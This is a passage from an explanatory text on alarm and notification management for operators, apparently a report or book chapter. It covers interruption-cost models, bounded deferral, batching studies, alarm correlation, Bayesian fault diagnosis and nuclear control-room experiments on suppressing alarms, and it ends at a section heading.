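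### When is an interruption worth its cost?

Unlike the operator in the example, most people are already busy when alerts arrive. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) derived a rule for such cases in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, while working on e-mail at Microsoft Research. Under their rule, a system interrupts the user when the expected harm from delaying an alert exceeds the expected harm from interrupting.

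They call the cost of interruption the expected cost of alerting (ECA). Software can rarely be sure what a person is doing, so it averages over the possibilities:

ECA = sum over activities of (probability of the activity × cost of interrupting it)

The probabilities come from evidence such as the person's calendar, their typing and the sound in the room. How disruptive an alert is also depends on its form. A box that covers the person's work until they close it disrupts them more than one that fades by itself.

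On the other side is the expected cost of delayed action (ECDA), which is the value of the best action available now minus the value of the best action available later. This is hard to work out for every message, so Horvitz and colleagues sort messages into classes and give each class a steady rate of loss. The expected criticality (EC) of a message is then

EC = sum over classes of (probability of the class × loss per minute in that class)

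Multiplying EC by the minutes of delay gives the expected cost of delayed review (ECDR). However, a person who gets no alert will still look at their messages eventually, so an alert is worth only the delay it saves. If w is the expected number of minutes before the person would look unprompted, the expected value of transmitting the alert (EVTA) and its net value (NEVA) are

EVTA = EC × w

NEVA = EVTA − ECA

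The assistant should interrupt if NEVA is above zero. Suppose a message has a 10% chance of being urgent, with a loss of 5 units for each minute of delay, and a 90% chance of being ordinary, with a loss of 0.1. Its expected criticality is 0.59 units a minute, so if the person would next look in 20 minutes, the alert is worth 11.8. There is a 70% chance that the person is concentrating, when an interruption causes a loss of 15, and a 30% chance that they are idle, when it causes a loss of 1, so the expected loss from interrupting is 10.8. NEVA is therefore 1, and the assistant should interrupt, though only by a small margin. If the person would look in ten minutes anyway, the alert would be worth 5.9 and the assistant should wait.

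The rule also covers batches, where the assistant adds up the values of several messages and subtracts the disruption caused by one longer interruption. If the disruption from each separate interruption is scored at 10.8, three messages worth 6 each would not justify interrupting three times, but a single alert about all three would be worthwhile if its disruption scored less than 18. Horvitz and colleagues caution that adding the values overstates the total when messages concern the same matter, as most alarms from a single fault do.

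The time until the person next looks is hard to predict because it depends partly on the alerts themselves. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked office workers to turn off their e-mail notifications and found that some then checked their e-mail more often and others less often. An assistant that starts sending fewer alerts therefore has to measure w again.

The evidence that software can estimate criticality was limited in 1999. Horvitz and colleagues trained a classifier on about 1,500 e-mails. Its scores for 200 messages received over three days correlated closely with human ratings (0.9), but the ratings came from only one person, who had helped to build the system.

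During an alert flood, an interruption does harm mainly by delaying the operator's response to other alerts. In the four-alert example, the operator finishes B one minute before its deadline, so an interruption of more than a minute would cause a loss of 60, however trivial the message. An unread e-mail usually loses value gradually, whereas leaving a filling tank may do no harm for nine minutes and a great deal in the tenth. Assuming a steady rate of loss would understate the danger just before the deadline, so a plant needs the more general calculation that compares the best action now with the best action later.

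### Waiting for a better moment

The rule above compares interrupting now with leaving the person alone. Bounded deferral adds a third choice, in which the assistant waits until the person is free but delivers the alert after a fixed time limit even if they are still busy.

Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out how long the limit should be. Let c be the cost of interrupting a busy person, f(t) the loss from a delay of t minutes, and g(t) the probability that the person is still busy after t minutes. With a limit of t, the expected cost is

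(c + f(t)) × g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × (−g′(s)) ds

The first part covers a person who stays busy until the limit, when the assistant has to count both the interruption and the full delay. The integral covers a person who becomes free earlier, at some time s, when only the delay up to that point counts. Differentiating shows that a longer wait pays as long as

f′(t) < c × (−g′(t) / g(t))

The assistant should hold an alert for another minute if the expected benefit of avoiding an interruption is greater than the loss from the delay. That benefit is the harm an interruption would do, multiplied by the chance that a person who is still busy becomes free within that minute.

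Busy office workers become free quickly. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, analysed 4,803 busy spells among 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within two minutes. If spells end at a constant rate, that rate is about 1.4 a minute. If an interruption does 10 units of harm, waiting is better unless delay does more than about 14 units of harm a minute.

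The same study estimated that a four-minute limit would have cut the e-mail alerts arriving at busy times from 20 to 4 for one of two employees and from 80 to none for the other. The researchers calculated these figures from a week of logs and did not test whether either employee worked better.

An operator who will probably be busy for the next hour has about a one in 60 chance of becoming free each minute. If an interruption does the same harm as before, waiting is better only if delay does less than about 0.17 of harm a minute. If the operator will not become free at all, waiting doesn't help, because the alert will interrupt just as much at the limit as at the start, and the operator will have less time to act on it.

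An alert with a hard deadline must also arrive early enough for the operator to do the work. A three-minute job due by minute 10 must reach the operator by minute 7. In the four-alert example, B, C and D must arrive by minutes 1, 4 and 5 respectively, even if the operator could start each one immediately.

Some plants use severity to decide which alerts can wait. Abd Alrahman, Abratenko and colleagues (2025), in *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab*, describe a particle detector near Chicago that holds hundreds of tonnes of liquid argon. Critical alarms there text the coordinator on duty at any hour. If a non-critical alarm occurs outside business hours, the system holds the message until business hours begin. Engineers prefer to set non-critical alarms at a reading's ordinary high and low limits and critical alarms at more extreme ones,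 so a reading that keeps getting worse overnight should reach a limit that sends a message at once.

### Does batching help?

*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised field experiment with 237 smartphone users in India. For two weeks, an app delivered each person's notifications on one of four schedules: as usual, every hour, three times a day (9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm) or not at all.

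People who received their notifications in three batches a day reported less inattention than those who received them as usual, by 0.65 standard deviations. They also felt less stressed and more productive, and unlocked their phones about 37 times a day compared with 57. Hourly batches made almost no difference, except that people felt less interrupted. People who received no notifications were more anxious than those who received them as usual, by 0.56 standard deviations, and no more attentive. Even the group with three batches worried more about missing something important.

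Most of these results are self-reported, and Fitz and colleagues tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The analysis also left out 108 participants who completed too few of the surveys. The experiment delayed notifications, but participants could still open any app to check for urgent messages.

A fixed schedule is a crude way to defer alerts because it ignores what the person is doing. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a 2026 paper on short waits while AI agents work, cites research showing that interruptions are least disruptive at natural breakpoints. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports similar results from a five-day field study of a coding assistant that offered help unprompted 229 times. Developers accepted help most readily at natural boundaries in their work, such as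 after submitting code. They dismissed 62% of offers made just after they had declined one of the assistant's edits. The frequency of interruptions matters too. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) cites an experiment in which a coding assistant that chose when to interject improved productivity, but participants preferred it only when its interjections were limited and spaced out.

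Language models still tend to speak too soon. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people to hold group chats about research or travel plans. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped and marked where each should have appeared. The researchers then showed the chats to 15 models one turn at a time, and each model had to decide when to post a given message.

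On average across all the configurations tested, the models chose a moment that at least one participant considered ideal 19.0% of the time, and posted before anyone would have wanted the message 46.4% of the time. People who had not taken part in the chats did somewhat better on the same task, at 23.7% and 39.7%. The best configuration, which used Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, outperformed these people on ideal moments, at 32.8%. When the models could see the whole chat, they found an ideal moment 57.8% of the time, so they could often recognise a good moment in hindsight.

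The models' written reasoning suggests why they did worse live. In 92.8% of the explanations for posting a message, the model argued only that the message was relevant at that point. It considered waiting in just 0.14%. In terms of the deferral rule, the models estimated the value of the message but not the chance of a better moment.

### Why office results do not carry over to emergencies

In an office, a better moment to deliver an alert usually comes within minutes, since activities such as coding and group chat have natural breakpoints. A plant upset may not have any until it is over. In the final minutes at Milford Haven, an assistant waiting for a quiet moment would still have been holding its alerts when the explosion happened.

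The delays also differ greatly in length. With batches at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm, a message that arrives at a random time of day or night waits four and a half hours on average. That may be acceptable for a social message, but an operator facing alert B has four minutes.

Alarms also depend on one another more than most e-mails do. A low flow, a closed valve and a rising level may mean little separately but point to a blockage together. If an assistant holds back the low-flow alarm because it looks minor, the operator may not be able to make sense of the other two.

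The office studies measured outcomes such as stress, acceptance and the number of interruptions, but not whether people missed a dangerous fault. They give some support for using quiet periods to batch routine notices, such as reminders about maintenance that can wait until the end of a shift. An assistant that does this should stop batching when a flood of alerts begins and judge each alert by its deadline.

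### Uncertain probabilities

An assistant is rarely certain that an alert is true, so it can multiply the loss from missing the alert by the probability that the fault is real. In the four-alert example, suppose D might be false while the others are certain. Dropping C loses 10, and dropping D loses an average of 30 multiplied by the probability that D is real. The assistant should therefore drop D rather than C if that probability is below one in three.

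The same uncertainty about A would not change the plan. Even if A were probably false, the operator could work on it from minute 6 to minute 9, when it would be too late to finish C or D. An assistant therefore needs good estimates only for alerts that compete for the same time.

Such estimates are hardest to make for rare faults, because there are few past cases to learn from. Small errors can change whether the assistant interrupts. In the e-mail example, lowering the estimated chance that the message was urgent from 10% to 5% would cut the value of the alert from 11.8 to 6.9, and the assistant would stay quiet.

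Quickly checking whether an alert is real may be better than guessing. Suppose the operator finishes B at minute 3 and spends half a minute checking a second sensor that shows for certain whether D is real. The operator can then handle D if it is real, or C if it is not, and still finish A at minute 9.5. If D has a one in three chance of being real, the check reduces the expected loss from 10 to 3.3. An assistant could suggest this check instead of presenting an uncertain ranking as settled.

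### Lists that move while the operator reads

An assistant may have reason to reorder its list as deadlines approach and estimates change, but reordering can make the list harder to use. If a screen shows 20 alarms with the newest at the top, and new ones arrive as fast as they did at Milford Haven, each alarm drops off the screen after 48 seconds. An operator who looks away to check a gauge may then have to search for the alarm that prompted the check.

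Ranking by urgency can also reorder alarms when nothing new has happened. Under the rule of cost per minute left, C would overtake A at 6 minutes 40 seconds. By then, an operator following the best plan would be working on A, and C would need three minutes of work with only 20 seconds left. The assistant can avoid this switch by checking whether the operator still has time to deal with an alarm before moving it up.

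The FAA guidance requires a way for the crew to identify the newest or most urgent alert when several share a level, and suggests listing it at the top of that level. Grouping by level limits how much the list moves, since a new advisory cannot push a warning down. A control room assistant could go further by keeping the alert the operator is working on in a fixed place and reordering the rest only when the operator finishes a job or asks for an update. Until then, new alerts could appear in a separate area. The FAA's test for spoken alerts would also suit this display, with a new alert interrupting only if waiting would delay the response to something more urgent. Designers would need to test such a list in a simulator, because a list that stays still is easier to read but may be out of date.

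## When should several alerts be merged into one?

Suppose the pump in VanCamp's example, which raised alarms for pump stopped, low flow and low pressure, feeds oil through a furnace. The slower oil picks up more heat, so within minutes the operator receives a fourth alarm, for high temperature at the furnace outlet. A single message would be better, such as "Feed pump stopped 10:02, furnace overheating, start standby pump". It leaves out the low flow and low pressure because they are consequential alerts and add little.

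The high temperature is also an effect of the stopped pump, but it determines how long the operator has to act. If engineers rated the pump alarm medium and the temperature alarm high, the merged alert should be rated high. It should also have the earliest deadline of any alert in the group, or merging could push an urgent problem down the list.

Alerts belong together when they share a cause and the operator would handle them with the same action. Starting the standby pump should clear all four alarms here. Two pumps that fail for separate reasons may raise alarms in the same minute, but each needs its own response.

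### Rules that engineers write in advance

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report sorts alarm processing into four classes. Nuisance processing removes alarms with no operational importance. Redundant processing removes true alarms that add no new information, and significance processing removes true alarms that matter little compared with a larger event. Alarm generation creates new messages.

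| Class | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Status: separate routine status messages from alarms that need action | "Standby pump available" goes on a status screen |
| Nuisance | Plant mode: remove alarms that are normal in the current mode | Low pressure during start-up |
| Redundant | Multiple set points: keep only the most severe alarm on one reading | "Level very high" replaces "level high" |
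| Redundant | Known state: remove alarms that always accompany a well-defined situation | The usual alarms after a pump stops |
| Redundant | Cause and effect: keep the cause and remove its effects | "Pump stopped" stays and "low flow" goes |
| Significance | Relative importance: remove minor alarms during a major event | Small faults on the steam side when a reactor fails to shut down |
| Generated | Hierarchy: raise one alarm for a whole system | "Cooling system unavailable" |
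| Generated | Event pattern: recognise a familiar set of alarms and name the likely cause | "Probable feed pump failure" |
| Generated | Missing event: raise an alarm when something expected does not happen | Control rods not fully inserted in time after an emergency shutdown |

In the report's simulator study, the nuisance rules removed about 50% of alarms, and adding the redundant rules raised this to about 75%. A 75% reduction would shrink a flood of 100 alarms to 25, which is still a flood if they arrive within ten minutes. Operators preferred the largest reduction and identified no important information that the rules had removed, but this doesn't show whether they also performed better.

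The missing-event rule also covers alarms that fail to arrive. When the feed pump stops, a low-flow alarm should follow within seconds. If it doesn't, the flow sensor may have failed, or the pump may still be running and its "stopped" signal may be wrong. An assistant that hides low-flow alarms as expected effects should still check that they arrive and alert the operator if they don't.

Rules like these work only in the situations they were written for. Hiding the low-flow alarm makes sense while both pumps are off. But once the operator starts the standby pump, low flow means the pump isn't working, and the rule would hide the alarm that matters most.

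### How software finds the groups

Network engineers call this kind of merging alarm correlation, as in *Intelligent Search of Correlated Alarms from Database containing Noise Data*. Software can look for related alerts using their timing, their statistics, the connections between machines, or their similarity to past floods of alerts.

The simplest method groups alerts that arrive within the same time window. *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (Mysore, 2026) tested LOGOS, a system that groups messages from computer logs, on five business outages. Widening one of its windows from two hours to eight cut the number of groups per outage from 26.2 to 8.4, but the top ten candidates then led to the true cause in three outages instead of four. A difference of one outage is weak evidence, but it fits the risk that a wider window takes in more unrelated events.

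LOGOS also requires messages to be linked by shared names, such as the name of a disk or a task. It ignores names that appear almost everywhere, because they would tie unrelated faults together. In the week before an outage, administrators received a median of 1,658 alerts, which LOGOS reduced to a median of 12 groups.

**Statistics.** Some systems measure how often two alerts occur together compared with chance. *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems* (2024) describes one that uses pointwise mutual information:

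PMI(A, B) = log [P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))]

A score above zero means that the alerts coincide more often than they would by chance, not that one causes the other. *BSODiag* (2025), which diagnoses mass server failures, searches events from the same day and data centre for pairs where one failure makes another very likely. It then has to separate causal pairs from pairs that only share a cause. If a power failure stops both a server and a network switch, their alerts belong in one group, but neither should be the group's headline.

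A map of how equipment is connected lets software trace a problem to its source, even when the source sends no alarm. In *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) simulated faults on the layouts of real communications networks. Choosing the device with the earliest critical alarm found the cause in 65% of 200 incidents. It failed in all 12 incidents where a whole site lost power, because a site without power cannot send an alarm. A language model that read the alarms also failed in all 12. Two other methods followed the network's connections from the devices that sent alarms; one found the site in all 12 cases and the other in 10.

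Mandarapu and Kunkunuru designed both the simulator and the two successful methods, and real sites may have battery-powered alarms. Even so, the result shows that the headline of a merged alert may have to name equipment that has raised no alert.

Older plants may not have a reliable map of how their units are connected. *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (Neshastegaran, Norouzifar and Izadi, 2020) builds one from the order of past alarms. *LMT* (2026) uses the text of alarm records to learn which units tend to have trouble before others. Both methods find typical sequences, so they may miss a connection through which no fault has spread.

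**Past floods.** The same fault often produces similar alarms in a similar order. Parvez (2023), in *Development of Data-Driven Methods for Alarm Flood Monitoring and Analysis*, uses this to compare a flood with earlier ones while it is still going on:

1. The software starts when ten alarms have arrived within ten minutes.
2. It discards past floods that involved none of the same plant units, and then those that share no alarms with the current one.
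3. It lines up the current sequence with each remaining flood, rewarding matches and penalising gaps. Alarms that occurred almost together can match even if their order is reversed.
4. It ranks the past floods by similarity and updates the ranking as new alarms arrive.

Suppose a past flood ran "pump stopped, low flow, low pressure, high temperature" and the current one runs "pump stopped, low flow, high vibration, high temperature". Each match adds 1 point and each skipped alarm subtracts 0.2. The three matches add 3 points, and skipping low pressure and high vibration subtracts 0.4, for a total of 2.6. Dividing by 4, the highest possible score for floods of this length, gives a similarity of 0.65.

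Parvez tested the method on 103 floods from six months of records at an oil refinery's coking plant. At the start of one test flood, 11 others had similarity scores between 0.82 and 0.90. They came from the same plant units and had similar causes, but all 11 happened in the three days after the test flood. By the end of the test flood, the best match from an earlier date scored only 0.1, so an operator on duty that night would have had no useful precedent. The method could have helped with the later floods if someone had recorded what caused the first.

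### Inferring a cause with Bayes' rule

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Software uses it to work backwards from alerts to the fault that best explains them.

Suppose the flow is low and the operator has not received a "pump stopped" alarm. Either the pump has stopped or a valve beyond it has closed. In past records of such cases, the cause was a closed valve 75% of the time and a stopped pump 25% of the time. A gauge between the pump and the valve should show low pressure if the pump has stopped, but not if the valve has closed.

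| Evidence | Probability if the pump stopped | Probability if the valve closed |
|---|---|---|
| Low-flow alarm | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Low-pressure alarm | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| "Pump stopped" alarm | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The low-flow alarm is equally likely either way, so it leaves the chance of a stopped pump at 25%. Adding the low-pressure alarm gives

P(pump stopped) = (0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 75%

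If the "pump stopped" alarm then arrives, the probability rises above 99%. If the alarm is overdue, the probability falls to about 13%, which suggests a faulty pressure gauge. The lower figure assumes that the pump can still send a signal. If a power cut has prevented that, the missing alarm is no evidence either way and the estimate should stay at 75%.

The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the two faults is present. *ALARMS* (2012), a design for managing aircraft alerts, uses a model called noisy-or, which allows for several causes at once. If one fault sets off an alarm with probability p and another does so independently with probability q, the two together set it off with probability

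1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

For example, if a stopped pump overheats the furnace 80% of the time and a fuel valve stuck open overheats it 95% of the time, the two together overheat it 99% of the time.

### Alert storms in cloud systems

Large cloud services face the same problem on a greater scale. In *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied an internet company with more than 200 systems. Over 70% of these systems produced at least 200 alerts a minute on average. Many of the alerts had nothing to do with failures. Some came from limits set too low, and others from routine events such as nightly restarts.

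AlertGuardian first removes this noise. It divides time into one-minute windows and adds an artificial alert to each one, to imitate an alert that is always on. A model then learns which real alerts tend to occur together, using a graph that links alerts and records how often each pair coincides. The model also compares the alerts' details, after replacing individual machine identifiers with a general label so that it can learn from similar machines. It scores each real alert from 0 to 1 on its association with the artificial one, and treats alerts that score 0.7 or more as noise.

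A language model, DeepSeek V3, then reads the remaining alerts for each minute, along with relevant manuals and records of past incidents. If it judges that nobody needs to act, the system sends nothing. Otherwise, the model writes a report with up to five key alerts, the probable cause, an explanation and a suggested fix.

A group of language-model agents looks for alert rules that keep producing noise. They may propose combining two rules that detect the same fault, or raising the level of processor use that triggers an alert from 40% to 60%. Another agent replays past alerts to check that the new rule would still catch the critical ones, and engineers approve or reject each proposal.

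Yu and colleagues tested the system on nine days of data from four services, with about 10.7 million alerts and 618 incidents. They trained the noise model on the first six days and tested it on the last three.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Alerts removed as noise | 93.8% to 95.5% |
| Alerts removed by keeping only high-severity ones | 84% to 85% |
| Root cause identified correctly (gaming service only) | 90.5% |
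| The same without manuals and incident records | 82.5% |
| Rule changes that engineers accepted | 375 of 1,174 (32%) |

Engineers accepted 81% of proposals to delete duplicate rules, but only 11% of those to change when a rule applied. Human review therefore seems necessary, especially for rules that would silence alerts at certain times.

Removing noise cut the gaming service's alerts from about 300,000 a day to 15,000. That is still about ten a minute, ten times the rate that counts as a flood at a refinery console. The service had about 15 incidents a day, so roughly 1,000 alerts remained for each one, and most of the merging therefore has to happen in the summary.

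The noise filter may also remove alerts that matter. On the gaming service, its F1 score, which combines the share of kept alerts that were critical with the share of critical alerts it kept, was 0.92. The filter could have lost up to 15% of the critical alerts and still got that score. It is particularly weak on slow faults, because a real fault that persisted through the six days of training could look much like the artificial noise.

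The average time to recover from a failure on the gaming service fell from 156 minutes to 21. This before-and-after comparison covers one service and has no control group, so other changes may have caused part of the improvement.

### A second fault inside the group

The main danger of merging is that a new fault may look like an effect of the first. Suppose the feed pump has stopped and the furnace's fuel valve has also stuck open. Either fault can cause a high temperature. If the assistant merges the temperature alarm into the "pump stopped" alert, the operator sees no sign of the valve fault. The operator starts the standby pump and turns to other work while the furnace keeps heating.

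Even with accurate probabilities, an assistant can miss a second fault when the first already explains the alarm. For example, suppose the fuel valve has a 0.1% chance of being stuck, and the temperature alarm has a 0.01% chance of sounding when nothing is wrong. If the alarm sounds while the pump is running normally, the chance of a stuck valve rises to about 90%. If the pump has stopped, the alarm raises that chance only to about 0.12%, because the stopped pump already explains the heat. The assistant is right to consider a second fault unlikely, but when there is one, the alarm gives almost no warning of it.

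Second faults are also more likely in a crisis than such figures imply. The one in 1,000 estimate holds only if the valve and the pump fail independently, but at Milford Haven one electrical storm disturbed several units at once. A model that ignores common causes will underestimate the chance of a second fault and merge alerts too readily.

A conspicuous but harmless event can also hide a real fault that occurs at the same time. In one of Mysore's cases, a missing configuration file was slowly disabling a management console while several network adapters happened to be disconnecting and reconnecting. A language model given the raw alerts wrongly identified the adapters as the cause, but with the groups from LOGOS it partly identified the real fault 18 hours before the outage.

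To reduce the danger, a merged alert should show how many alerts it contains and open on request to a full list with times and current readings. Operators in the nuclear simulator study wanted removed alarms to remain available so they could confirm what had happened. However, they often gave up scrolling through alarm lists when busy, so a list mainly helps someone who already has a reason to look.

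The assistant should therefore point out alerts that the inferred cause does not explain. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2023) uses a measure of conflict between pieces of evidence:

conflict = log [(P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … × P(eₙ)) / P(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)]

A result above zero means that the pieces of evidence occur together less often than chance would predict. For two alerts, the measure is pointwise mutual information with the sign reversed, so the same statistics can show whether alerts fit together.

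For example, a column's inflow might be high in 10% of readings and its outflow low in 10%. By chance, the two would coincide in 1% of readings, but they coincide in only 0.1% because the flows normally rise and fall together. The conflict is log(0.01 / 0.001), or about 2.3. The software then adds a possible fault to the evidence and repeats the calculation. If a blocked outlet occurs in one reading in 1,000 and produces this combination 90% of the time, the result falls to about −4.5, so a blockage would explain the conflict. This kind of check might have drawn attention to the debutaniser at Milford Haven.

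This check would not catch the stuck fuel valve, because a stopped pump could also explain the high temperature. The assistant therefore has to keep testing the group as the situation changes. Once the standby pump is running, flow and pressure should recover within a minute or two, and then the temperature should too. If the temperature stays high, the assistant should take the temperature alarm out of the group and present it as a new alert with its own priority.

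*A Topology-Aware, Memory-Centric Architecture that Separates Root-Cause Derivation from Root-Cause Explanation* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for computer services. Its software silences familiar noise but brings an alert back if the reading jumps, drifts steadily or starts to move with readings from related services. In the furnace example, the assistant would have reason to split the group if the temperature climbed faster than a stopped pump could explain, even before the operator restored the flow.

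### When order and timing carry meaning

A merged alert that shows only a headline and a count omits the order in which the original alerts arrived, which is sometimes the best evidence of the cause. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) gives the example of a circuit breaker that opens and cuts off a power line. The open breaker explains a later voltage alarm but not an earlier one, so the same two alerts in reverse order need a different diagnosis.

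The interval between alerts can matter as much as their order. Suppose a stopped pump usually takes several minutes to overheat the furnace and does so within the first minute only 1% of the time, while a stuck fuel valve would set off the temperature alarm within that minute with the usual 95% probability. If the alarm arrives in that minute, the chance of a stuck valve rises from 0.12% to about 9%, which is high enough to justify a quick look at the valve. *Analyzing Complex Systems with Cascades Using Continuous-Time Bayesian Networks* (2023) uses a model that accounts for such intervals to analyse alarms at the European Spallation Source, a research facility in Sweden where one problem can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms.

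Operators also use the timing of alarms. Many in the nuclear simulator study said the sequence helped them understand what had started a disturbance and how it had developed. They relied on it more in the later stages, after finding out which parts of the plant were affected. In an earlier American test, hiding the alarms that normally follow a reactor shutdown halved the number of unusual alarms operators missed, but one operator objected that the timing of those normal alarms helped the crew follow events.

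Recorded times are not always reliable, however. Device clocks may disagree, and some systems check equipment only every few minutes, so an effect can appear in the log before its cause. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru included both problems in their simulated networks. They also found that the earliest alarm pointed to a root cause in 77% of 4,539 alarm bursts from a real network. But they had to infer the causes from a chart of which alarm types lead to others, which may favour a rule that assumes causes come first.

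A merged alert can briefly list each event with its time, for example "Pump stopped 10:02:10, low flow 10:02:14, furnace hot 10:02:50". If the furnace alarm had come at 10:00, two minutes before the pump stopped, the assistant should keep it separate unless the clocks could be wrong by that much. When two alerts are about a second apart and their clocks may disagree, the assistant should mark their order as uncertain and use other evidence to decide which is the cause.

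## What may be hidden from the operator?

When an assistant merges several alarms into one alert, such as "Feed pump stopped", it can hide the related low-flow and low-pressure alarms to different degrees. It can leave them on the screen with a low priority, suppress them, or filter them out so that the operator can't retrieve them.

Filtering out gives the cleanest screen but carries the most risk, because designers cannot foresee every fault and an alarm that seemed useless to them may turn out to matter. Operators also use minor alarms to check that a shutdown is going as expected. Suppressed alarms can still be retrieved, but the operator must first suspect that they exist and then spend time fetching them. Prioritising hides nothing, but the operator has to pick out the important alarms from the rest. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report set out these trade-offs in 2000 and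 noted that nobody had published an experiment comparing the three methods.

### Early simulator experiments

Nuclear engineers had by then been testing alarm reduction for almost two decades. In 1982 the Halden Reactor Project, a research centre in Norway, tested HALO (Handling Alarms with Logic), a system that filtered alarms using rules. In the test, inexperienced students looked at still displays and identified the fault. The filter made them more accurate on some faults but no faster.

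Baker, Hollnagel and colleagues (1985) then ran a more realistic test. Seven crews of two operators worked through 12 simulated disturbances with three versions of the alarm display, two of them filtered. The filter removed about half the alarms, and operators could not retrieve them. Overall, operators detected 81% of events early in a scenario but only 51% of later ones. The main purpose of filtering was to help operators notice new faults among many alarms, but it did little to prevent this drop. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report cautions that the experiment changed the display and the filtering together, so it cannot isolate the effect of either.

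In Japan, Fujita tested a Mitsubishi system that showed every alarm, coloured red if the operator had to act, yellow if automatic equipment should respond, and green if the alarm only reported status. Nine crews of three experienced operators used this system and an ordinary one in simulations with one or more faults. They identified the first fault no faster with the colours, but detected the second fault faster in three of four scenarios and took control action sooner in two of four. Fujita concluded that the system made operators less fixated on the first fault.

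The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American industry body, tested 15 licensed operators on a simulator of the alarm system alone. Operators missed half as many unusual alarms when they used a screen that hid the usual shutdown alarms as when they used a conventional panel of lit tiles. The change from tiles to a screen probably does not explain the gain by itself, because operators in these tests generally got information faster from tiles.

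Halving the number of alarms did not help in the HALO test, while Fujita's crews improved with every alarm still visible. The studies used different displays, faults and operators, so they do not show which method is best. A plausible explanation is that operators benefit when an unexpected alarm stands out. Colour can achieve this, as can removing expected alarms. A filter that removes half the alarms may still leave a new fault hard to spot among the rest.

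### The experiment of 2000

John O'Hara of Brookhaven National Laboratory and his colleagues designed the experiment in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report to separate these effects. They brought 12 operators from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland to a full simulator at Halden. The operators averaged about ten years of control room experience, already knew the simulated plant's basic design, and trained on the new screens for at least two days before the test.

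The researchers varied three things:

- **The number of alarms removed.** One version removed none, another removed nuisance alarms (about 50% of the total), and a third also removed redundant ones (about 75%).
- **Where the removed alarms went.** They moved either to a hidden list that operators could call up or to a separate low-priority screen that stayed in view but made no sound.
- **The display.** Operators saw a full set of about 1,400 alarms on fixed tiles, a small set of tiles with a message list, or a message list with alarms built into diagrams of the plant.

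Testing every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers chose eight designs. Each of the six two-person crews used each design twice, once in a simpler scenario and once in a more complex one, for 16 trials per crew and 96 in all. The scenarios lasted 30 to 45 minutes and included a burst steam generator tube and the loss of the main transformer in a snowstorm.

An expert compared each crew's actions with an ideal response worked out beforehand, and the simulator recorded how well the plant performed. To measure situation awareness, the researchers paused each scenario three times, blanked the screens and asked operators what had been happening, what was happening and what would happen next. Operators also rated their own workload.

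The alarm design had no measurable effect on the state of the plant. Crews scored about 78 on average for their actions when the system removed no alarms, 68 when it removed only nuisance alarms, and 76 when it removed both nuisance and redundant alarms. The researchers found this puzzling because they had expected performance to improve steadily as the number of alarms fell.

Situation awareness changed during a scenario. The table shows averages of the report's scores for the display that combined a few tiles with a message list. Higher scores are better.

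| What happened to less important alarms | Early in the scenario | Late in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| They stayed among the other alarms | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| They moved to a separate low-priority screen | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| The system suppressed them | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Suppression gave better awareness than the separate screen early on and worse awareness later. A difference in pattern this large would appear less than 1% of the time by chance alone. Operators may have needed the minor alarms later to confirm what had happened, but the experiment did not test this. Late in the scenario, suppression did no worse than leaving every alarm in place, so it may have missed a benefit without doing harm. The researchers thought operators had remained aware of the critical information, because the other measures showed no matching decline.

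### Why were the effects so small?

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report attributes the small effects to well-designed alarms and operators who could get their information elsewhere. When the message list filled up, operators switched to the tiles or the plant diagrams. One said he stopped using the alarms once he understood the disturbance. If operators can compensate for a poor alarm display this way, studies will find smaller differences between displays.

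This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment could not confirm it. The researchers suggested repeating part of the study in a conventional control room, and adding one test with no alarm system and another with only the alarm system. If the explanation is right, alarm design should matter more where operators have less information from other sources, as at Milford Haven.

The sample was also small. The researchers considered whether flaws in the design, the scenarios or the measurements had hidden real differences, but they did not discuss the number of crews. Suppose the difference between two alarm designs varies from crew to crew with a standard deviation of 16 points, which is about the typical spread of scores within one design. With six crews and one type of scenario, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

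2.57 × 16 / √6 ≈ 17 points

A difference of 10 or 15 points could therefore easily go undetected. The researchers also expected some of their significant findings to be due to chance, because they ran many tests at the 10% significance level.

The operators' opinions were much clearer. Ten of the 12 preferred suppression to the separate low-priority screen. They said the screen held little useful information, might distract them and could be mistaken for the main list. Ten also ranked the largest reduction first, and all 12 ranked the version with no reduction last.

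These preferences are good evidence about which display operators would accept, but they do not show that suppression is safe. Operators cannot easily judge the importance of an alarm they never saw. In the trials with the separate screen, they could see the removed alarms and noticed nothing important, but they were busy handling a disturbance. Their scores late in the scenarios were better with the screen that most of them disliked. In an earlier Japanese study, three operators supported an alarm filter that did not improve their performance.

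The experiment's 16 scenarios also gave the rules few chances to go wrong. Rules that hid something important in one disturbance out of six would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in all 16. One operator said he wanted the maximum reduction only if he could assume the logic was 100% correct.

### How plants hide alarms today

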